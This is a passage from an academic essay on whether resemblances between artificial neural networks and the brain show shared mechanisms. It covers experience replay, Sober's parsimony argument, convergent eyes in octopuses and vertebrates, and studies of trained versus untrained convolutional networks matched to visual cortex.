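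A design can also change until only its name remains. An engineer might start with a network that processes one part of a picture at a time, then replace the choice of a single part with a weighted average of all the parts, because training can adjust a smooth average more easily. A second engineer might make all the weights equal to save computing time. The component would then select nothing, but it could still be called "attention" in the code. Bahdanau and colleagues describe a similar limiting case of their own program, which turns back into the ordinary encoder and decoder if the decoder always receives the encoder's last forward-reading state.

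### Experience replay and the hippocampus

Even an imperfect copy can test an idea about the brain. Hassabis and colleagues point out that psychologists and neuroscientists often have only vague notions of the mechanisms behind their concepts. Building a mechanism into a machine forces researchers to be precise about it. If the machine can then do the task, the mechanism is sufficient for that task, at least when combined with the machine's other parts.

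One of their main examples is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. DQN stored some of its experiences and trained on them again later, a technique called experience replay. Successive moments in a game are very similar, so learning from them in order can make training unstable. Replay avoids this problem and gets more use out of each experience.

Hassabis and colleagues, who all worked at the AI company DeepMind, say theories of animal memory directly inspired experience replay. In one prominent theory, the brain's hippocampus records an event after a single exposure. The neocortex then learns gradually from that record during sleep or rest, while patterns of activity from the event recur in both regions. Hassabis and colleagues suggest thinking of DQN's store of past experiences as "a very primitive hippocampus".

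*Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1991) had already presented experience replay as a way to speed up slow learning methods. The earliest statement of the memory theory that Hassabis and colleagues cite dates from 1995, so it cannot have inspired the original technique, though it may have influenced DQN's designers when they adopted it. Work on artificial networks also influenced the memory theory. Hassabis and colleagues say that theorists originally proposed the theory to solve a problem known from these networks, which tend to lose an old task while learning a new one.

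Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, justifies replay on engineering grounds. Existing programs used each experience once and threw it away, which was wasteful when experiences were rare or hard to obtain. If Lin arrived at replay without drawing on research about the hippocampus, its resemblance to hippocampal replay is more independent than the story of borrowing implies and deserves more weight than a copy would. It would still not be discovered convergence, because Lin built replay into the program.

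Lin also tested what replay contributes, using a simulated agent that searched a 25-by-25 grid for 15 pieces of food while avoiding four enemies. Lin trained several versions of the agent in 300 environments and tested them on 50 others. Replay made learning significantly faster, but in one of two studies agents without it reached about the same final level, and in the other the gap seemed to be closing. Lin then tried replacing replay with a model of the environment that predicted the result of each action. Agents with a perfect model did about as well as agents with replay, while those that had to learn the model did worse.

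Replay was therefore sufficient to speed up learning in this task, but it wasn't the only way to do so. The result shows that a brain could benefit from replay, but only evidence from brains can show that the hippocampus works this way. Kriegeskorte and Golan point out that a network can draw on biology and match an animal's overall performance without being a good model of how the animal's brain does the task. They recommend comparing the two systems' errors and reaction times for particular stimuli, as well as their internal activity. These comparisons are necessary because artificial networks are so flexible that success at a task does little to identify the brain's mechanism. With enough units, even a network with one layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function.

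Hassabis and colleagues expect workable designs for general intelligence to be very rare among all possible designs, and they note that the human brain is the only existing proof that such intelligence is possible. If only a few designs can work, the success of a borrowed one is more informative, because that design is probably close to the brain's. But this premise concerns human-level general intelligence. Most borrowed components have been tested on much narrower problems, which can have more than one good solution, as Lin's survival game did.

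### Judging a component under a neutral name

McDermott's remedy can easily be applied to Lin's program by calling the replay store G0034 and describing only its operations. Each entry contains a situation, an action, the situation that followed and the reward. After every game, G0034 selects between 4 and 12 of the last 100 games, favouring recent ones, and passes their entries to the learning procedure in reverse order, leaving out actions that the agent would now be unlikely to choose. Removing G0034 slows learning, and a perfect simulator of the environment can replace it.

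From this description, the causal role of G0034 is to give the learning procedure more examples than the agent's latest actions provide. A programmer who read it without knowing the original name might call the component a log. By the same description, an animal's hippocampus would share this role if it kept records of single events and presented them again to a slower learning system, and if learning suffered when an experimenter blocked the presentations.

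On the theory that Hassabis and colleagues describe, the hippocampus does keep such records and present them again, which is a substantial match in procedure. They also report that when a rat pauses at a choice point, its hippocampal activity resembles the activity seen later, when it runs along the available paths. G0034 cannot do anything like this, because it contains only events that have already happened. In Lin's experiments, the environment model, which was the alternative to replay, predicted the results of actions. The hippocampus may therefore combine two functions that Lin gave to separate components, and G0034 is at best similar to it in one of them.

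### When a borrowed design adds evidence

A borrowed design can provide good evidence about the brain if removing the borrowed feature from a machine destroys an ability and alternatives to the feature also fail to produce it. The first result shows that the machine depends on the feature. The second makes it likely that any system with the ability needs something similar. If the brain has both the ability and the feature, it is reasonable to infer that the feature does the same job there.

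The attention step does not meet this standard, because the program could still translate without it, though less well. Bahdanau and colleagues also tested Moses, a conventional program that translates phrase by phrase and used no neural network. On the full set of test sentences, Moses scored 33.3, while RNNsearch scored 28.5 even after longer training. On sentences without unknown words the two were nearly level, with Moses at 35.6 and RNNsearch at 36.2. Moses had the advantage of an extra 418 million words of text, but its performance shows that good translation did not require attention. Experience replay does not meet the standard either, since Lin's agents could learn without it and an accurate model worked just as well.

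Elastic weight consolidation, a method for learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, comes closer. Hassabis and colleagues trace it to studies in which animals learned a task and some of the connections between their neurons grew stronger and became harder to change. When experimenters erased these changes, the animals forgot the task. The artificial method estimates how important each weight was for the old task and holds the more important weights more firmly near their old values. Ordinary networks lack this protection and tend to forget. The similar effect of lacking protection in both systems is better evidence of a shared function than the fact that engineers borrowed the idea. But according to the theory of memory behind the comparison with DQN, replaying old experiences among new ones also prevents forgetting. The network results therefore support the need for some kind of protection,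 while the case that brains use this particular kind rests on the animal experiments.

The differentiable neural computer is a network that reads from and writes to a separate memory. Hassabis and colleagues say that its design follows theories of human working memory, in which a central controller uses separate stores. The network could find the shortest route through a map like that of a subway. LSTM networks, an older type in which control and storage are closely intertwined, could not do this at the time, so separating the two seemed to explain the newer network's success.

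However, conventional computers also keep the processor apart from the memory, so the separation is not specific to psychology. The names of this network and its close relative, the Neural Turing Machine, also refer to computing. The result favours separate storage for this kind of task, wherever the engineers got the idea. But it rules out only one alternative, because the failure of LSTM networks in 2017 doesn't show that every network without a separate memory would fail.

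## The case that shared descent is the better guide

Comparative biologists often trust a similarity more when two species inherited it, because relatives tend to share the mechanism underlying a trait as well as its visible form. Species that evolved a trait separately may share only the features their environments required. On this view, a match between an artificial network and a brain is weak evidence of how either one works, even if the match is improbable.

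### What relatives inherit along with a trait

In *Psychological categories as homologies*, Ereshefsky (2007) contrasts two ways of studying wings. One, analogy thinking, is to ask what any wing needs to fly, such as an aerodynamic shape and some rigidity. The other, homology thinking, is to ask where each kind of wing came from. History can explain why birds have one pair of wings and insects two, whereas the requirements of flight can't. Bird wings evolved from the forelimbs of dinosaurs, while insect wings, on the account Ereshefsky follows, evolved from the gills of many-segmented crustaceans.

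Ereshefsky wants psychologists to study mental states in the same way. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind group mental states by the inputs that cause them and the behaviour they produce, so a human and an alien could both be in pain with no historical connection. Ereshefsky, like Paul Griffiths and Mohan Matthen, objects that this leaves out facts that explain a great deal. Rhesus monkeys, for example, express fear differently depending on the social environment they grow up in, and their shared ancestry explains why these are all cases of fear.

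The argument for shared descent is mainly about how to classify and explain traits. Homologous parts, such as the limbs of mammals, can have quite different causal roles, so descent is a better guide to how a part develops and what it is made of than to what it does.

Even there it has exceptions, some of which Ereshefsky describes. Two species of grasshopper have inherited the same song, but one makes it by rubbing its forewings with its legs and the other by rubbing its legs with its mandibles. The song apparently survived while the body parts that make it changed. Humans and chickens likewise have homologous digits that develop by different processes.

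Biologists also need tests for homology. One is position. Two species of the fish *Tilapia* wag their tails differently, but ethologists treat the movements as homologous because they come at the same point in the courtship ritual. Another is complexity, since a highly specialised trait is unlikely to have evolved twice. This test relies on the same reasoning as the case for convergence, because both start from a match that would be improbable as a coincidence. Biologists explain the match by a common ancestor, but that explanation isn't available for a network and a brain.

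### When parsimony favours the same inner cause

The primatologist Frans de Waal applies the argument from descent to the minds of apes. *Are we in anthropodenial?* (de Waal, 1997) describes Georgia, a chimpanzee who would fill her mouth with water when she saw visitors coming, wait among the other chimpanzees for minutes if necessary, and then spray the visitors. It also describes Binti Jua, a gorilla who picked up a three-year-old boy after he fell into her enclosure at a zoo near Chicago and carried him to a door. Some scientists attributed the rescue to a confused maternal instinct.

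De Waal argues that parsimony, the principle that an explanation should assume as little as possible, supports the case for ape sympathy. Sceptics usually cite the same principle to conclude that ape sympathy is too much to assume. De Waal responds that humans and apes are close relatives, so a large gap between their minds is also a big assumption. "If two closely related species act in the same manner," he writes, their mental processes are probably the same too. He adds that observers must know the species well. A grinning rhesus monkey looks delighted to a human, but it bares its teeth when it feels intimidated.

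In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, Sober (2000) works out when this argument succeeds. Suppose two species share a behaviour. Mechanism M causes it in one species, but in the other the cause could be M or an alternative, A. Biologists can place each hypothesis on a family tree and find the smallest number of evolutionary changes it requires.

| Situation | Fewest changes if both species have M | Fewest changes if one has M and the other A |
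|---|---|---|
| Both may have inherited the behaviour, and their remote ancestor had neither M nor A | 1 | 2 |
| Their remote ancestor already had A | 1 | 1 |
| The behaviour evolved separately in each lineage | 2 | 2 |
| The two species are known to have different physical states behind the behaviour | 2 | 2 |

Parsimony favours a shared mechanism only when two species inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor. The mechanism could then have evolved once and passed to both species, whereas two different mechanisms would need at least two changes. When the behaviour evolved separately, both explanations need the same number of changes. Sober's example is "slave-making" in ants and humans, where the shared name is no reason to expect shared psychological causes.

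Parsimony also doesn't settle whether a relative has some additional ability. Humans, for example, form beliefs about other people's beliefs. That ability must have evolved at least once whether or not chimpanzees have it too, so counting evolutionary changes doesn't favor either answer. To show that chimpanzees have the ability, researchers need to find them doing something that would require it.

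Sober doesn't value parsimony for its own sake. He thinks it matters here because it reflects how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence. His argument needs three assumptions. A descendant must be more likely to have a mechanism if its ancestor had it than if its ancestor lacked it. No outcome may be certain or impossible. Finally, once two lineages have split, each must evolve independently of the other. It follows that

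P(one species has M | the other has M) > P(one species has M | the other has A)

so finding M in one relative is evidence of M in the other.

The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the species are related. Suppose, for illustration, that the common ancestor was equally likely to have mechanism M or A, and that each descendant has a 90% chance of having the same mechanism as the ancestor. The probability that one descendant has M is then 0.82 if the other has M and 0.18 if the other has A, a likelihood ratio of about 4.6. If the lineages split so long ago that the chance is only 60%, the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, and the ratio is less than 1.1. De Waal's argument is therefore much stronger for apes than for fish.

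Sober doubts that the argument extends to computers. Computers share no ancestors with people, and designers built them to behave in certain ways. But he notes that ancestry is only one kind of common cause. Students of the same teacher resemble one another, and if one person has influenza, a neighbour is more likely to have it too. A shared task could also be a common cause. If a brain performs the task with M, that is some evidence that the task favours M, which makes M more probable in a network trained on the same task.

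The tie for separately evolved behaviours is consistent with this, because counting changes leaves out how probable each change is. If hardly any mechanism except M could perform the task, a behaviour that evolved twice would probably have evolved through M both times.

### Evidence of ancestry and evidence of a common demand

Whales and fish have similar body shapes and fin-like limbs. Darwin (1859), in *On the Origin of Species*, warned that such adaptive resemblances are "almost valueless to the systematist", the biologist who classifies species by descent. Animals from very different lines can come to look alike by adapting to the same conditions. Darwin still used the same features as evidence that whales are related to one another, because whales also share many other traits.

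Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, express Darwin's warning as a likelihood ratio. Let p be the probability that a lineage has a certain feature. Two unrelated lineages both have it with probability p × p. Two lineages that split very recently will almost always agree, so both have it with probability of about p. The ratio in favour of common ancestry is therefore roughly

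p ÷ p² = 1/p

and a feature that selection makes very common is weak evidence of ancestry.

The reverse is true for a common demand. Suppose that a streamlined body has a probability of 0.9 in lineages that need to swim fast and 0.1 in others, while a useless organ has a probability of 0.01 in every lineage.

| Feature that two species share | Likelihood ratio for recent common ancestry | Likelihood ratio for a common demand |
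|---|---|---|
| Streamlined body, in two fast swimmers | 1.1 | 81 |
| Useless organ | 100 | 1 |

The figure of 81 is (0.9 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1), which assumes that the two lineages are separate. If they had split very recently, the second streamlined body would add almost no evidence to the first, and the ratio would be only 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9.

Much of the dispute about convergence and descent therefore disappears once the two hypotheses are separated, because neither side has to reject the other's evidence. Biologists who reconstruct family trees discount adaptive similarities because selection would have produced them even without shared ancestry. Cao and Yamins need similarities that selection or training would produce regardless of ancestry, because they want to know what object recognition demands of a visual system.

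The same reasoning can help detect copying. Two pupils may each work out the same right answer, but if they make the same strange mistake, one probably copied from the other. Likewise, if a network matches the brain in a feature that helps with the task, the demands of their shared task are a good explanation for the match. A match in a useless or arbitrary detail would suggest that the detail was copied from one system to the other.

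Sober and Steel show that Darwin's rule is too broad, because not all selection has the same effect. Directional selection pushes lineages towards a trait, which makes a match between unrelated species more probable. Stabilising selection preserves whatever trait a lineage already has. In their simplest model, the ratio for common ancestry is

1 + ((1 − p)/p) × e^(−2rt)

where t is the time since the lineages split and r is the rate at which the trait changes. With p = 0.1 and 2rt = 1, the ratio is 4.3. If stabilising selection halves the rate of change, it rises to 6.5, because relatives keep the inherited trait for longer.

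A useful feature can be good evidence of common descent, particularly if lineages could have settled on many other versions of it. The genetic code, which assigns amino acids to sequences in DNA, is an example. It is nearly universal and serves the same purpose everywhere, yet biologists regard it as strong evidence of common ancestry. Sober and Steel suggest that stabilising selection explains why the code is so widely shared, as it may explain why the limbs of humans, bats and horses have the same framework of bones.

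### The eyes of octopuses and vertebrates

The octopus eye has a single chamber and a spherical lens, much like a fish's. Older experiments suggest that an octopus also focuses as a fish does, by moving the lens instead of reshaping it. Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system*, call the eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) a classic example of convergence. The last common ancestor of molluscs and vertebrates had no eye that could form an image.

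Behind the lens, octopus and vertebrate eyes differ considerably. Light reaches the light-sensitive cells directly in an octopus, but in a vertebrate it first passes through several layers of other cells. Hanke and Kelber (2020) explain in *The Eye of the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* that the light-sensitive cells are also of different types, rhabdomeric in the octopus and ciliary in vertebrates. The vertebrate retina contains further neurons that process the signal before it leaves the eye. The octopus retina lacks these layers, and its light-sensitive cells send their fibres straight to the optic lobes of the brain.

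Some of the image processing missing from the cephalopod retina seems to take place in the optic lobe. A century ago, Santiago Ramón y Cajal noticed that the outer part of a cephalopod's optic lobe resembles the inner part of a vertebrate's retina, and he called it the "deep retina". Gavriouchkina and colleagues tested his idea by measuring gene activity in single cells of a bobtail squid. They found only four types of retinal cell, two of them light-sensitive, but 26 main populations of cells in the adult optic lobe, most of them neurons. They also found a chemical signal that runs from the optic lobe back to the retina, which supports Cajal's comparison. Cephalopods and vertebrates may therefore process images in similar ways in different organs.

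| Similarity | Function | Mechanism | Ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chamber with a lens | Strong evidence that both eyes focus an image | Both bend light with a lens, but the cells and proteins behind it may differ | Very weak evidence, because the need for a sharp image favours this design |
| Layered neurons in the vertebrate retina and the squid optic lobe | Some evidence that both carry out early visual processing | Some evidence of similar circuits, but in different places | Weak evidence without a match in genes or cell types |
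| Related genes active in both eyes | Weak evidence, because one gene can serve several purposes | Evidence of some shared cell machinery | Good evidence of inherited genes, but not of an inherited camera eye |

The last row refers to a finding that more than 60% of the gene transcripts in the octopus eye have counterparts in vertebrate eyes. Some of these genes probably do work that any cell needs, so the percentage overstates how much the eyes have in common as eyes. A visible match between lenses can reveal little about what they are made of. Gavriouchkina and colleagues found that squid lenses contain two families of protein that evolved separately, one found only in cephalopods and the other only in the larger group of animals that includes molluscs.

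Someone who inferred the wiring of an octopus's retina from a fish's eye would get it wrong. The same inference would work much better for a mouse or a human, because all vertebrates inherited the same kind of retina. Descent is clearly a good guide here, but it would mislead someone who predicted an octopus's lens from the eye of *Nautilus*, another cephalopod, which sees through a pinhole. A fish's eye is a better guide to the octopus's optics than *Nautilus* is.

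### Parallel evolution and deep homology

Two lineages can also evolve a trait separately while building it with machinery that both inherited, which biologists call parallel evolution. Outside demands lead different machinery to a similar result in convergence, while in parallel evolution inherited ways of developing also steer the lineages towards that result.

The gene Pax-6 helps start eye development in both mammals and flies, even though Ereshefsky counts their eyes as separate inventions. Switching the gene on in the wrong part of an animal can make an eye grow there. *Gene expression mapping of the neuroectoderm across phyla* supports the view that eyes evolved several times from ancestral light-sensing cells. It describes the similarities between them as deep homology, which means that separately evolved organs share inherited genes or cell types.

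On a strict definition, parallel evolution requires the inherited machinery to cause the repeated trait directly, so a shared gene near the start of development isn't enough. Pax-6 sets off a long series of later steps that build the eye, and if those steps differ, the eyes are still largely convergent. *Ciliary photoreceptors in sea urchin larvae indicate pan-deuterostome cell type conservation* leaves open whether flies and vertebrates inherited the use of Pax-6 and its partner genes in eyes or recruited them separately. Light-sensitive cells in sea urchin larvae lack these regulators, which could be a loss or the original condition.

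Inherited machinery can also acquire a new use. According to *Co-option of the limb patterning program in cephalopod eye development*, a network of genes that shapes the legs of flies also shapes the limbs of vertebrates and cephalopods, although their common ancestor probably had no limbs. Cephalopods have reused this network to develop their eyes. Matching genes would therefore be a poor guide to what the finished organ does.

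*Developmental Principles* lists three possible explanations for an apparent convergence: the lineages inherited the relevant genes, evolved the same mechanism twice, or evolved different mechanisms with similar results. It dismisses the second as inherently unlikely. This would be a serious problem for anyone who infers a shared mechanism from convergence, but it concerns genetic mechanisms. Two systems with entirely different genes, or none, could still carry out the same procedure. The squid's "deep retina" may be a partial example.

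Parts of the same organ can therefore differ in how independently they evolved. Gavriouchkina and colleagues propose that the eye of the common ancestor of squid, flies and vertebrates may already have had two types of light-sensitive cell and two groups of neurons. Lamb (2009), in *Evolution of vertebrate retinal photoreception*, also finds the ciliary and rhabdomeric types of light-sensitive cell less distinct than some biologists have supposed. If so, the lenses evolved more independently than the cells behind them. When two lineages use the same inherited machinery, a match between them is better evidence that they share a mechanism but worse evidence that they faced the same demand.

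### Descent in a machine that copies a brain

A copied design satisfies Sober's first assumption for the features the engineer copied. If Hubel and Wiesel had found a different arrangement of cells in the cat's visual cortex, Fukushima's network would probably have had a different layout. In its layout, then, the network descends from the brain. The assumption fails for features the engineer ignored. Fukushima's network would have had the same electronic hardware even if neurons used different chemicals.

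Copying also lacks the main advantage of biological descent, which is that animals inherit even the parts no biologist has discovered. This is why one species can be a good guide to the unknown machinery of a close relative. An engineer can deliberately copy only what neuroscientists have described, correctly or not, so a network that copies the known layout of visual cortex gives little reason to expect that it also matches the cortex in ways still unknown. Training on human text, however, can pass on habits that nobody has described.

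Descent in the fuller sense does occur between artificial networks. A developer can make two copies of a trained network, with all its weights, and train each on a different task. Each copy begins with every mechanism of the original, including those nobody has identified, so what researchers find in one is good evidence about the other. No brain has passed its connections to an artificial network in this way.

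## How much of the match between convolutional networks and visual cortex was built in

Convolutional networks began as imitations of the visual cortex. Decades later, neuroscientists found that the trained networks respond to pictures much as neurons in the cortex do. Only the part of this match that the copied layout would not produce without training counts as independent convergence.

### What engineers took from the visual cortex

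Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1980 repeated Hubel and Wiesel's sequence of simple and complex cells, so its later S-cells responded to larger and more elaborate patterns. The S-cells learned their patterns from unlabelled examples, but Fukushima fixed the connections from S-cells to C-cells in advance. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network with a similar layout on labelled pictures of handwritten digits, using the errors at the output to adjust the weights in every layer. *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021) lists LeCun's LeNet, the Neocognitron and HMAX, a model of object recognition from neuroscience, among the early designs inspired by the brain. AlexNet kept the same basic layout in 2012 but had many more units and learned from far more photographs.

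| Feature of a convolutional network | Origin | Present before training? |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit receives input from a small patch | Simple cells | Yes |
| The same filter repeats at every position | A simplification of the cortex, which has edge detectors for every part of the visual field | Yes |
| Pooling tolerates small shifts | Complex cells | Yes |
| Later layers combine the results of earlier ones and cover larger patches | Hubel and Wiesel's sequence of stages | Yes |
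| The pattern that each filter detects | Training | No |
| The responses of deep layers to objects | Layout and training together | In part |

Repeating the same filter across the image is the least exact of these borrowings, because a neuron can't copy its connections to a neuron elsewhere in the cortex as a program can copy a filter. *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* therefore regards shared filters as only a crude approximation of how the cortex is arranged. Shared filters still give a network a substantial head start. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* describes them, along with local connections and the sequence of layers, as hardcoded knowledge about the spatial structure of images.

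The layout also builds in a rough order. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* explains that AlexNet's units cover larger parts of the picture from one layer to the next, as neurons do along the primate visual pathway, so we should expect early layers to roughly resemble early visual areas and late layers to roughly resemble late ones. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, found this order in 10 of 14 trained networks when people looked at ordinary pictures of objects.

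Some trends of this sort appear without training. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* compared how well rats and VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights, recognised objects that had been shifted, rotated or resized. Even with random weights, successive layers matched the rats' pattern of successes and errors increasingly well.

### The match with IT cortex in 2014

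Nobody had designed the responses of the deep layers, so these could be a discovery. Two groups compared them with IT cortex in 2014.

Daniel Yamins and colleagues recorded from V4 and IT while monkeys looked at pictures of objects in varied positions against unrelated backgrounds. They selected and trained their network for recognising objects, using other pictures and no recordings. To predict the response r at a recording site, they used a weighted sum of the activities in one layer of the network:

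r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the activities of the units. Yamins and colleagues fitted the weights w on some of the pictures and tested the sum on the rest. The top layer predicted about half of the non-noise variation in IT responses, much more than earlier models of vision did. Across many candidate networks, those that recognised objects better also tended to predict IT better.

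The recordings determined the weights w but not the activities x. Testing on new pictures shows that the weights do more than fit the old responses. But the activities of thousands of varied units in a layer could be combined into a useful prediction for many neurons that respond to pictures, whatever the network had learned. Comparisons with other networks are therefore essential.

Seyed-Mahdi Khaligh-Razavi and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte used a different method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), which measures how differently a system responds to the two pictures in each pair. This gives one list of differences for the network and another for the brain area, and the score is the correlation between the lists. RSA doesn't require pairing units with neurons.

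Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte compared 37 models with inferior temporal (IT) cortex in humans and monkeys, and a deep network trained on labelled photographs came closest. Its features fully accounted for the IT data only after the researchers reweighted them to fit IT and added features that separated animate from inanimate objects and faces from other things. The network led the other models without these changes, but the full match depended partly on IT data and on knowledge of how IT divides objects.

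Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam also question how demanding the test was. The correlations between the network and the human brain were below 0.2, and the benchmark for a full match, based on how well people's brains agreed with one another, was only about 0.15 to 0.2. When they repeated the comparison with less noisy scans, AlexNet and two other networks matched the early areas V1 to V3 about as well as people's brains matched one another for ordinary pictures of objects. None of the 14 networks did so in the higher areas that process objects. In monkeys' V4 and IT, by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam's figures, the best networks accounted for only about 50 to 60% of the explainable variation.

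### How independent the vision engineers were

Cao and Yamins call the computer vision researchers whose networks best predict neural responses "the most independent of sources", but concede that these researchers may have used models "inspired by people who were inspired decades earlier by neuroscience".

Judging whether a feature of a network arose independently of the brain requires tracing where the feature came from. The layout of convolutional networks came from the visual cortex, even when the engineers who used it had no interest in neuroscience. An engineer in 2012 could use filters and pooling without ever having heard of a complex cell, and the network would have the same layout as one built by an admirer of Hubel and Wiesel.

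Some later researchers have deliberately sought a match with the brain. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes a search that repeatedly varied the layout of convolutional networks and kept the layouts that best matched the brain. The resulting networks had random weights, yet they matched the brain better than networks trained to classify pictures. This match was built in, because the search used brain data to choose the layouts. Even a network with random weights may therefore depend on brain data.

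The obvious test for the networks Cao and Yamins discuss is to keep the inherited layout but leave the networks untrained. If they still match visual cortex, the match came from the layout, so it hardly matters that the engineers worked independently.

### Untrained networks of three kinds

Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) ran a version of this test in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* reports that they built untrained convolutional networks, fully connected networks and vision transformers. In a fully connected network, each unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and combine information from all of them using attention, the weighted average that Bahdanau and colleagues introduced for translation. Kazemian and colleagues enlarged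 the last layer of each network by orders of magnitude and used weighted sums of its random features to predict brain scans of people and recordings from monkeys' V4 and IT.

The convolutional networks improved greatly as they grew wider. Some rivalled a trained AlexNet on monkeys' IT. In people, the best came close to AlexNet in early visual cortex and reached about 70% of its performance in higher areas. The fully connected networks and transformers improved only a little with width and remained much weaker.

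Two further experiments identified what mattered in the convolutional layout. Kazemian and colleagues removed the step that sets negative values to zero. Performance dropped sharply, and widening the network no longer helped, which makes sense because a weighted sum of any number of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. They also scrambled the pixel positions, so that each filter received scattered points instead of a connected patch. Performance fell again, although the number of weights stayed about the same.

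These results weaken the argument from convergence. The best untrained convolutional network was far worse than AlexNet when the researchers used its features to sort photographs by type of scene. It matched the brain without being good at this task, so the match can't be a sign that it had found the brain's solution. In terms of the likelihood ratio, a fairly high score is quite probable even without a shared function if the network has the borrowed layout. Wang and Ponce (2025), in *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, conclude that structure alone can help explain the match.

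Cao and Yamins had cited the poor scores of untrained networks as evidence that predicting neurons is difficult. The newer networks are wider, which probably explains much of the difference, since a very wide layer offers far more random features to choose from. But width alone was not enough, since the other two types of network did not catch up.

The 70% figure may overstate what the layout contributes to AlexNet, because the random networks in this comparison were much wider than AlexNet. A strict untrained control would have the same architecture as the trained network. AlexNet with random weights might do considerably worse, in which case training contributes more than the remaining 30%.

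Earlier researchers had made the stricter comparison, with mixed results. Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, tested two versions of AlexNet and concluded that architecture contributed more than learned weights to the match with IT. In a later paper, *Neural responses in early, but not late, visual cortex are well predicted*, they reported that untrained networks predict responses well only in early areas. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well, After Training and Fitting*, compared nine architectures with human IT, using 62 pictures of objects. The evidence that training contributes to the match is thus better for late areas than for early ones, at least in people.

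### A reversed result at V1

If the layout were enough in early areas, training might even worsen the match by adapting the filters to a particular task. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026), which first appeared in April 2026, seemed to show this. Leutenegger trained a small network with three convolutional layers on 8,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, which raised its accuracy at sorting pictures into ten categories from 10% to 75%. But on scans of three people looking at 720 pictures, the RSA score for V1 was 0.053 for the untrained network and 0.022 for the trained one.

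The result depended on how Leutenegger measured similarity. In August, Leutenegger (2026) reported in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* that the untrained network's advantage appeared when both networks received the test pictures at 224 by 224 pixels and vanished at the size used in training. In the same paper, even a single number per picture, its average brightness, matched V1 slightly better by this measure than the untrained network did, with a score of 0.054.

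In November, Leutenegger's *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) traced the apparent advantage to a step in preparing the scans. A scan divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and each voxel has a typical response to pictures. If the researcher leaves these typical responses in the data, RSA mostly measures how strongly each picture excites V1 as a whole. Differences in overall strength also dominate the untrained network's list of differences more than the trained network's, so the untrained list correlates better with the list for V1, even though the two networks are about equally good at predicting how strongly a picture excites V1.

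Leutenegger checked this explanation on a second set of scans, from eight people. The untrained network led the trained one by 0.116 with the typical responses left in, but trailed by 0.012 after the standard correction removed them. Weighted sums avoid the problem because the equation for each voxel includes a constant that absorbs its typical response. With that method, the trained network led in all eight people.

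Leutenegger has added notes to the earlier papers, including *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026), saying that the untrained network's lead is not robust. That paper had reported that a single pass through the training pictures reduced the match with V1 by 25 to 90%, depending on the learning rule. The question is not fully settled, because the untrained network still leads in the scans of three people when RSA uses a distance measure that typical responses can't affect. It has no such lead in the scans of eight people.

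### Splitting a score between layout and training

The scans of eight people give suitable numbers for separating the contributions of layout and training. Leutenegger predicted the response of each voxel in V1 from a network's first layer and correlated the predictions with the real responses. The typical correlation was 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the same network with random weights. The simplest split is

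0.395 = 0.342 + 0.053

which credits the layout with 87% of the score and training with 13%.

These percentages depend on the scale. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that the predictions account for, so one could equally well write

0.156 = 0.117 + 0.039

Training now accounts for 25%. Neither figure is the correct one, so a claim that "most" of a match comes from the layout should include the scale used.

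The untrained network's score also reflects more than its layout. Leutenegger divided each picture into a grid of 16 squares and recorded only the brightness and local contrast of each, giving 32 numbers. Predictions from these numbers scored 0.417, higher than predictions from either network, which used 512 numbers each. Much of the networks' accuracy may therefore come only from information about where a picture is bright or has strong contrast. Almost any system that processes pictures retains some of that information, so sharing it is very weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

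The network was small and had little training. Cao and Yamins report that large trained networks predict V1 considerably better than a standard set of hand-designed edge filters does, so the result doesn't establish a limit for convolutional networks in general. But it does show that an untrained network isn't enough as a control, and that a simple description of the pictures that doesn't use a network is also needed.

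The result was clearer in a region that responds to objects. The trained network did better than the untrained one by 0.022 in all eight people, and both did better than brightness and contrast. Training therefore improved the match in this region beyond what the network's layout or the pictures' brightness and contrast could explain.

### Networks without convolution

An untrained control keeps the borrowed layout, so the opposite test is to train a network with as little of that layout as possible. Vision transformers suit this test because they have no pooling stages modelled on complex cells, and any patch of the image can influence any other from the first layer. They still keep some of the older design, since they divide the image into patches and apply the same weights to each.

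Untrained transformers predicted cortical responses poorly in Kazemian and colleagues' experiments, but trained ones do very well. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 trained models with brain scans of ten people who had watched more than a thousand three-second videos. V-JEPA 2, a family of transformers trained on unlabeled videos, scored highest overall.

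Several very different models scored nearly as well. One was a transformer that learned to reconstruct the three-dimensional layout of scenes. Two others were versions of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. One version used a convolutional network and the other a transformer, and both learned from the same 400 million captioned pictures. Their similar scores are particularly informative because the two versions had different architectures but very similar training.

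If transformers match visual cortex much less well than convolutional networks before training but equally well afterward, the share of a convolutional network's score that comes from its layout depends on when we measure it. The following numbers are invented.

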